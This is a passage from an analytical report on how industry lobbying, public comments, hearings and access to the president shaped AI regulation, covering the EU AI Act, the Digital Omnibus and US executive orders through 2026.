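| Put duties on companies that apply GPAI models, not on those that build them | Google, Microsoft | Refused; every GPAI provider has some duties |
| Regulate only the most capable models | Google, Microsoft | Granted in part; only models with "systemic risk" have duties to assess and reduce risks |
| Drop the role of independent experts in checking models | Microsoft | Granted; companies may do the testing themselves |
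| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly refused; providers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Replace reporting on environmental impact with energy efficiency | Microsoft | Mostly granted; providers record energy use but need not publish it |
| Limit disclosure to AI-made images, audio and video | Microsoft | Refused; people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot |
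| Let companies judge whether their own systems are high-risk | Many firms | Granted, if they document the judgment and register the system |

The Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

Companies did worst on whether there would be rules for GPAI and on what ordinary users would be told, and better on who checks compliance. That broadly fits Culpepper's argument, because a newspaper reader can easily grasp that chatbots should identify themselves but will seldom follow an argument about independent evaluators. Copyright was as technical as testing, but on copyright the companies faced publishers and other rights holders, who are also an organized business interest. The record does not show that lobbying caused each concession. There was also a practical reason not to require outside testing, since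 few outside organizations could test a frontier model in 2023.

Businesses were also divided over GPAI. In September 2022 BSA, a software lobby group founded by Microsoft, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject GPAI rules. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign. If model builders had no duties, small companies using the models would have to do the compliance work. Allied for Startups signed anyway. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it says they have no vote on its positions.

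There is little academic work on who influenced the text. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) used responses to the Commission's public consultations to study what companies and other groups wanted. All types of group supported some regulation, but businesses wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. That matches the positions France and Germany took in 2023, although the study did not measure whether groups got what they wanted. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Emmanuel Macron lobbying openly, alongside the German open-source nonprofit LAION, for exemptions for open-source companies such as Mistral. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

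*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis, is the study closest to the question. It draws on confidential interviews with officials to examine how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council. Padeiro assumes from the start that lobbying had influence, so the thesis is more useful for learning how the companies lobbied than for judging whether their lobbying changed the Act.

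### Open letters and appeals

The best-known public appeal of the period was the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 22, 2023, which asked AI developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No developer paused, and no EU institution proposed a pause.

In April, a dozen MEPs, including the Act's two lead negotiators, published a reply to the pause letter. They thought some of its claims were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. Schyns's February report, published at least three weeks before the letter, had already described a step in Parliament toward classifying ChatGPT-like systems as high-risk. The letter therefore did not start the work on GPAI rules, though it may have made them easier for MEPs to defend.

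Corporate Europe Observatory, like the AI Ethics camp, objected to talk of existential risk, and added that such talk helped large companies get meetings with politicians and make vague promises about the distant future. The final Act partly reflects what each camp wanted. Its strictest GPAI duties apply to the most capable models, as the AI Safety camp wanted, and its high-risk list covers hiring, credit and policing, which the ethics camp cared about more.

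Civil society groups failed to stop the Act from letting companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk. More than 100 organizations signed a statement against the idea in the autumn of 2023. Parliament's legal service agreed with much of their criticism, writing that the compromise left producers wide room to decide for themselves and seemed to conflict with the Act's purpose. Negotiators adjusted the text but still accepted the principle in late October. Despite the size of the coalition and its expert support, no government was ready to hold up the Act for the groups.

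The letter from about 150 European companies had far fewer signatures than the pause letter but probably more effect. It warned that Parliament's rules would create a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. Cédric O, who helped organize it with the chairman of Airbus and a venture investor, sat on the French government's committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Five months later, France, Germany and Italy took much the same position. The organizers could make their case directly to ministers, so the letter probably repeated in public an argument that governments were already hearing in private.

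### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers in general terms and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in spring 2025 that model providers had better access than everyone else to the drafting of the AI Code of Practice. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that providers, including 15 US companies, attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Civil society groups, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to voting for questions with emojis on an online platform. Thomas Regnier, a Commission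 spokesperson, replied that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage" through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, though there is an ordinary reason to consult providers more closely than others, since they must follow the code.

The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and the Commission missed its May deadline. Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

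The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, three weeks before the GPAI duties began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks signatories to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models in many cases, which restored part of the independent checking that companies had kept out of the Act. Bengio had chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter. In Culpepper's theory, deference to experts usually helps business, but here it also gave a prominent safety advocate a direct role in writing the text. He got that role by appointment and did not need a large online following.

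The Code carries less legal weight than harmonized standards, which official standards bodies write. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, only those standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not yet asked for any GPAI standards.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part would delay and soften the AI Act, and the other would change data protection, privacy and cybersecurity rules.

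Companies had campaigned publicly for a delay, and in July 2025 more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The letter was a better guide to the outcome than the Commission's public reply.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the package with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations, and concluded that the Commission had adopted key industry messages. They said these included easier use of personal data for AI and wider exceptions for smaller companies. They also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs in the current parliamentary term, up from one in the previous term.

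A proposal may match a company's paper because the company persuaded officials, or because both reacted to the same practical problem. A fair test would also count the requests that the Commission refused and compare its text with papers from banks, small firms and national governments. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) took a more systematic approach, using software to compare lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches. Because nobody has a list of true cases of influence, the researchers could only check the results indirectly, against retweets and disclosed meetings.

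The official explanation for the delay is partly technical. Companies are supposed to follow harmonized standards to show that their high-risk systems comply. According to the research service's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled what the rules meant in practice. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies dominate the committees that write AI standards because NGOs lack the time and money. That might have affected the standards' content, but there is no evidence that companies deliberately delayed them.

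The other explanation is competitiveness. The Council describes simpler rules as key to the EU's long-term competitiveness on its policy page, *Simplification of EU rules* (2026). In 2023, Germany's economy minister Robert Habeck had similarly said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Industry welcomed the extra time, and Clancy (2026) reported this reaction among banks in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The worry is worth taking seriously because Europe has few companies that build leading models. Competitiveness also explains parts of the package that missing standards do not, such as a weaker duty to train staff in AI.

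Some critics of the AI Act thought that industry got too little. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act over-regulates, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) similarly advises companies that the extension gives them more time to prepare but does not materially reduce the work.

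Parliament approved the AI part on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on June 29. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for GPAI providers | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
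| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

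The Omnibus kept the GPAI duties and gave more power to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises GPAI providers. The GPAI chapter, which had attracted the most attention in 2023, therefore fared better in 2026 than the high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal.

Early in 2026, news outlets across Europe reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Legislators then added the new ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, to a package meant to reduce regulation. The ban was a simple remedy for a harm everybody could understand, and hardly anyone would publicly defend making such images. The same package delayed rules on AI in hiring and credit by 16 months, which drew much less public notice.

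The Council agreed on its negotiating position for the data half of the package only on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this position would open personal data to AI training and weaken data protection. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so one of the closest claimed matches between company positions and the Omnibus is not yet law.

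## Hearings and public comments: does volume count?

Lobbying over the EU AI Act took place mostly in private meetings, but US federal agencies take written comments from anyone, and Congress questions witnesses in public. Comments and hearings leave a record, so researchers can check whether camps that are loud online also take part in them, and whether having more people helps those camps.

### How a campaign reaches an agency

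Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that drafts a rule must generally invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Most agencies post the comments on regulations.gov, in a file called a docket. An agency can also ask for ideas without a draft rule by publishing a request for information, which may never lead to a rule.

In an online comment campaign, a group writes a letter, shares it with a link to the docket, and asks supporters to submit it under their own names. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such comments. Both writers call themselves "an everyday American", but one is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small business with clients in entertainment. The rest is almost identical, including a complaint that OpenAI and Google want special exceptions in copyright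 law. A thousand copies of this letter would give an agency the same argument as one copy, plus evidence that a thousand people were willing to sign it.

### Numbers against content

Mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules, according to a 2022 study by Steven Balla and colleagues that Tran and colleagues cite. This is consistent with a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

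By contrast, Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a business advantage. The differing findings on numbers may be compatible if agencies notice when many separate organizations want the same change but discount copies of one letter.

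An agency's reply to a comment is a poor sign that the comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. By that reasoning, agencies answer detailed legal objections because ignoring them would be risky, but find little to answer in a form letter.

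Studies that compare a proposed rule with the final one can understate or overstate influence. If a company persuades officials before they publish the proposal, it has no reason to ask for changes later, and the comparison misses its influence. A comment can also look influential because it asked for a change that officials had already decided to make.

### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets at ten federal agencies. They included only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They then removed most of the comments:

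| Step | Comments removed | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| All comments collected | | 13,698 |
| Shorter than two pages | 10,452 | 3,246 |
| Unreadable files, extra attachments and copies from mass campaigns | 582 | 2,664 |

Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, about 61% of everything collected. The researchers removed them because earlier work had found that such comments rarely contain substance. Removing them is reasonable for a study of evidence, but the study therefore cannot be used to test whether volume matters.

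AI models extracted and classified the sources that each remaining comment cited. The next table compares commenters with businesses for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Research articles cited | Legal sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8.2 times as many | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 5.6 times as many | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 3.4 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
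| Trade associations and coalitions | No clear difference | 3.3 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many | 0.5 times as many |

Critics of the industry worry about information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying most of the technical material. Tran and colleagues find little support for this in the comments alone, since businesses cited less than any other kind of organization. However, companies often belong to trade associations, which cited far more law, so firms may leave the legal citations to them. A citation count also misses unpublished data and engineering knowledge, which a company can describe without citing anything.

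Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of the cases in which a commenter cited its own organization. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. The researchers could not test whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the dockets have not produced a rule.

### The AI Action Plan

The largest AI consultation drew a huge volume of similar comments. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office took comments from February 6 to March 15, and NITRD, the federal program that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates. The plan came out on July 23. It has no legal force, but Trump signed three binding executive orders the same day.

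More than nine in ten comments came from individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that about 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, with many focusing on artists. The plan does not mention copyright, although almost 9,000 submissions were about it.

Artists lost on volume, but the technology industry did not get everything it wanted. Companies wanted the government to declare that training AI on copyrighted work counts as "fair use", which needs no permission. The AI Action Plan does not address this, an omission that Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls a surprising snub to Silicon Valley. Trump was less neutral in his speech launching the plan, saying that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

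The 755 comments from organizations fared better, though unevenly. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, compared their common requests with the plan. The White House adopted calls for AI education, more energy and data centers, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which many organizations had also requested. The plan generally avoided proposing legislation, so the omission of a privacy law may be weak evidence of whose comments counted.

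*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software that sorts texts by topic and reached a similar result. Individuals wrote about AI's effect on life, other groups wrote more about developing AI, and the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

Neither comparison shows that companies' comments shaped the plan. The January order made American "global AI dominance" the goal before anyone commented, so the administration and the companies may simply have agreed. A request for information also has no draft to compare with the final text. Analysts can only compare what commenters asked for with what the plan included, and the result depends heavily on how they define a match.

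An analyst could count the plan's passage on state AI laws, for example, as the White House's own idea or as a partial win for the industry. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. IAPP listed this among the ideas that came from the administration, but *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes comments from OpenAI, Google and several venture capital firms asking for federal policy to override state AI laws.

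Organizations also write comments for audiences outside government. A comment can reassure members or donors even if no official acts on it. Many organizations released their submissions before the government did, and Tech Policy Press's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* collected them in a running list.

### Consultations where the numbers were small

The open-source camp, which wants developers to be free to publish AI models, did well in a much smaller consultation. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology, asked for public comments on models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, so people who have them can run and alter the model. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 comments. Individuals wrote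 74% of them. A third of those individuals stayed anonymous, and most supported open models.

The NTIA's report that July found many benefits in open weights, as most commenters had argued. However, it barely referred to the comments, so it is unclear whether they made a difference. The comments also did not reflect wider opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 23% of respondents supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47% opposed it, although the question mentioned biological weapons as well as the benefits of sharing, and the poll's publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favors regulation.

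The agency announced the consultation, which asked 52 questions, mainly through speeches at Washington policy organizations and an official notice. People had to follow the subject closely to hear about it, and most of those who responded had a direct stake. Members of an online developer community are much more likely than the general public to follow the subject closely and have a stake in it.

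Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this case with consultations in Australia and Colombia:

| Country | Comments | Share from individuals | What the government did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | 74% | Published a report with almost no detail on the comments |
| Australia | 510, of which 447 were public | 36% | Published a response that linked concerns to planned measures |
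| Colombia | 73 | 1% | Published the final document six days after comments closed |

The Colombian ministry released a draft first, so the draft and final versions can be compared, which is not possible for the Action Plan. The final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes from the consultation. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and used relevant ones.

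Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive". That seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and a town hall, then set up a temporary expert group that the researchers themselves link to the feedback. They recorded whether a government explained what it did with comments. This is a good test of openness, but officials can be influenced by a comment without acknowledging it, or thank people for comments they ignored.

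### Who gets to testify

Anyone can file a public comment, but witnesses need an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies building it serve national values.

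The evidence is strongest for the claim about benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI might one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

In some of Leach's other examples, the senator spoke before the executive. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and an Nvidia executive used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised the Chinese government's values at the first hearing, four hearings before the executive whom Leach quotes on China. Senators may have come to these ideas on their own or heard them from companies outside the hearings, and the transcripts don't show which.

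Leach also overstates the technology industry's share of the witnesses, describing them as "overwhelmingly" from the industry. In the paper's own table, eight of the 21 worked only for technology companies, and five others had past or present ties to the industry. The rest came from universities, the media and state government.

The AI Safety camp was well represented. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell all testified, and Bengio and Russell had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. Blumenthal acknowledged that experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this answer to the belief that AI is inevitable, but Blumenthal could equally have been making a realistic judgment about Congress. The camp had access to the senators but did not get its best-known request.

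### Which camps appear in the record

Carvão and colleagues used an AI model to sort the Action Plan comments into six worldviews, most of which resemble the online factions. Their paper came out a month before the plan, so it compares commenters with one another rather than with the plan. The table combines their account of who asked for what with IAPP's description of the plan.

| Camp | Who spoke for it | What it asked for | What the plan did |
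|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists, close to the Tech Right | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Light regulation | Made deregulation a central theme |
| Safety advocates | Anthropic | Required tests for national security risks | Supported testing and research, but set no guardrails |
| Public interest groups, close to the AI Ethics camp | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Legally enforceable bias audits | Called for removing references to diversity from a federal risk framework |
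| Open-source supporters | IBM, Meta | Freedom to release open models | Supported open-source and open-weight research |

All four camps filed detailed comments, so filing them does not explain why some camps did better than others. The administration's existing views explain it more easily.

Populists are harder to find because the classification has no category for them. Some of their concerns appear in 463 comments that received only one label because they contained no detailed recommendations. The commenters called AI a form of theft and warned about lost jobs and environmental damage, and some wanted development to stop. Their anger resembles that of anti-AI communities on Reddit, but analysts easily set such comments aside. IFP described over 90% of individual submissions as very short and non-substantive, and Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious.

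The comments are not representative of American opinion on AI, although Carvão and colleagues call them "a representative snapshot". People chose whether to write, and nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright, while national surveys find broad worries about jobs and the pace of development. The comments are better evidence of which groups can organize, but only rough evidence, because none of these studies matches commenters to their social media accounts.

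The Tech Right had other ways to reach the White House besides the comment docket. Trump announced the Action Plan at an event hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast, whose co-host David Sacks was then his AI adviser (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

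## Executive orders: influence through access to the president

A president, unlike an agency making a rule, can sign an executive order without inviting public comment. Three executive orders since 2023 have set much of federal AI policy.

White House staff and agency officials write an executive order in weeks or months, mostly in private, and only the president has a formal veto. The same president or the next one can revoke it with another signature. An order can bind companies only under an existing law, and it can't authorize spending that Congress has not approved.

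If access to the president shapes executive orders more than the number of posts does, policy should change when his advisers change or when they change their minds, even if the argument on X stays the same. The three orders fit this prediction fairly well, though nobody has compared them with post counts.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, January 2025 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Manage AI's risks while supporting innovation | Remove policies that hold back AI development | Strengthen cyber defenses and review the most capable models |
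| Models covered | At first, mainly those trained with more than 10^26 calculations | None | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What developers had to do | Report on training and share safety test results | Nothing | Nothing, but they may offer early access for up to 30 days |
| What became of it | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | It led to the AI Action Plan that July | Officials finished a framework in August but did not publish it |

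### Biden's order and the safety network

President Joe Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. It covered much more than frontier models. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labor disruption, which mattered most to the AI Ethics camp and to unions. The reporting rule came closest to what the AI Safety camp wanted. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. California's SB 1047 later used the rule's computing threshold.

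Companies helped shape the order, since seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for military work, had helped draft the reporting rule. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked in the Biden White House.

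Critics argued that a small group of donors was buying a place in government and steering officials toward distant dangers. RAND said its work was independent. Officials had good reason to consult RAND, since few institutions outside the AI companies knew much about frontier models, but the grants helped pay for that expertise. The grants do not explain the whole order, most of which dealt with other subjects.

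Either way, the camp influenced this clause through advisers and grants. The pause letter that spring had not led to a pause, but a few well-connected researchers helped write a legal duty. The letter may still have made officials more willing to listen to the researchers.

### Revoked within hours

Trump repealed Biden's order hours after returning to office on January 20, 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Three days later he signed a replacement that ordered the AI Action Plan and told officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so the reporting requirement lapsed. The department kept its AI testing office but renamed it the Center for AI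 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and companies continued to share models with it.

The Tech Right had argued online for this outcome for more than a year. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, so a forecaster who knew the platform and the election result could have predicted the repeal without following X. The camp may have influenced the platform, but several of the camp's leading figures also began backing Trump's campaign that summer, so it is hard to separate the effect of their posts from that of their money. The administration held the same position through 2025, including in a December order against state AI laws.

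### Mythos and the canceled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to selected organizations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street executives. By early May the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

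Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to lead the testing. The resulting draft let companies give the government access to their best models up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, attended briefings on the draft that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it.

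On May 21 the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way. Trump said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make the review compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk wrote on X that he had talked to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order. Semafor describes another route of influence, through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

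Most of these details come from unnamed people, some of whom wanted the order and had reason to blame Sacks. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he needed little persuading. The same source called the order "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes that remark to Sacks, but Axios does not name the speaker. "Doomer" is an insult from the online argument about AI, so the remark is a small sign that insiders can use language from that argument to dismiss a proposal.

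The camps that wanted stricter rules had more people on their side. That same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures signed a letter from Humans First urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. On May 22 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its numbers may be too high, but other polls also find majorities for regulation.

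Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within two weeks despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever. Wiles and Bessent attended the deciding meeting on Monday, June 1, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the new version that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

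### One number changed

Sacks came out of these negotiations with several wins, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The May draft leaked, so outsiders can compare it with the final order. The descriptions of the draft below come from Lennett and from *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

| What Sacks reportedly won or pushed for | May draft | Signed order |
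|---|---|---|
| Voluntary participation | Yes | Yes |
| A clause ruling out mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes |
| Only advanced models covered | Yes | Yes |
| A shorter review | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |

Sacks may have won the first three points during the earlier drafting, or may have defended them in June against officials who wanted mandatory reviews. Canceling the signing appears to have changed little except the length of the review.

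The length of the review matters to companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month period with six model releases. If all six had gone through the full review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time under the 90-day version and two under the 30-day version. The longer delay would have been a serious problem for a company that releases a new model every few months.

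The official text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) differs from some news reports of it. The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", not before public release, so the government could see a model well before the public does. Officials were to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides which models meet it. Other sections direct agencies to protect their own systems and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

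Analysts disagreed about how much the order changed. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that accelerationists still "rule the roost" and that the order would change little, because most large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. CSIS is more convincing about the effect on companies, since the order required nothing new of them. Cameron is right that the administration had changed its position, because in 2025 it had abolished the previous system for telling the government about new models and now it was building one.

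### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 they went through it at the White House with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to 高's report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

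The White House chose not to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on it who said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models qualified or who the trusted partners were, and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on September 10.

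The framework does not apply to open models. This exemption suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had argued against early limits on such models. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Even without lobbying, a review aimed at the most dangerous cyber capabilities would start with the closed ones.

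Three companies could comment on the draft framework. Outsiders could post about it, but they never saw its wording, so they could not argue over the text as opponents of SB 1047 had done.

### Did the podcast win it?

The strongest evidence that accelerationists owe their success to their online presence is *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), its network "now feeds ideas and talent directly into the White House". Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Sacks's co-host David Friedberg. Brad Gerstner, a frequent guest host, helped conceive Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. In September 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia interrupted an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who told the audience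 that fears of an AI catastrophe were a hoax.

Money and friendship would explain much of the same result. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024, two weeks before Trump appeared on the show. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him, and Andreessen gave millions. Sacks and Musk had known each other since the early days of PayPal. The four hosts were friends before they had a podcast, so the show and the access may both come from the same circle of rich investors. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that Sacks has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Those investments would give him a motive to influence policy, but they don't explain his access to the president.

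The podcast's four hosts can be roughly compared because they reach the same listeners. Jason Calacanis, the moderator, shares his co-hosts' enthusiasm for AI but often criticizes Trump over Iran and inflation, and he has no seat on the science council. Chamath Palihapitiya, a prominent Trump supporter, was mentioned in September for a new White House AI job, but it went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Friedberg is the strongest evidence that the podcast itself brings influence, since he has been a much less prominent donor than Musk or Andreessen, but he is also a friend of the council's co-chair.

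Bannon also hosts a popular podcast, and he once worked in the White House, but the order did not include the compulsory testing that he and the other signers wanted.

*All-In* probably helped Sacks. It made him well known outside venture capital and gave Trump a friendly platform in an industry that had mostly opposed him. But the influence that reporters have documented in May and June 2026 consisted of briefings, phone calls and a place in the deciding meeting. Someone with the same contacts could have done all of this without a podcast, and it is much less clear that the podcast's audience would have been enough without the contacts.

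The White House rejects the idea that one circle decides its AI policy. Spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions from a variety of subject matter experts". He also said Trump's open line to tech leaders had widened America's technological lead. The June order partly supports his first claim, since Trump heard from Wiles, Bessent and companies that disagreed with Sacks. But everyone in the reported accounts was an official, a former official or a technology executive, and none of the accounts describes a call from a union, a civil rights group or an AI safety organization.

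### A model that changed insiders' minds

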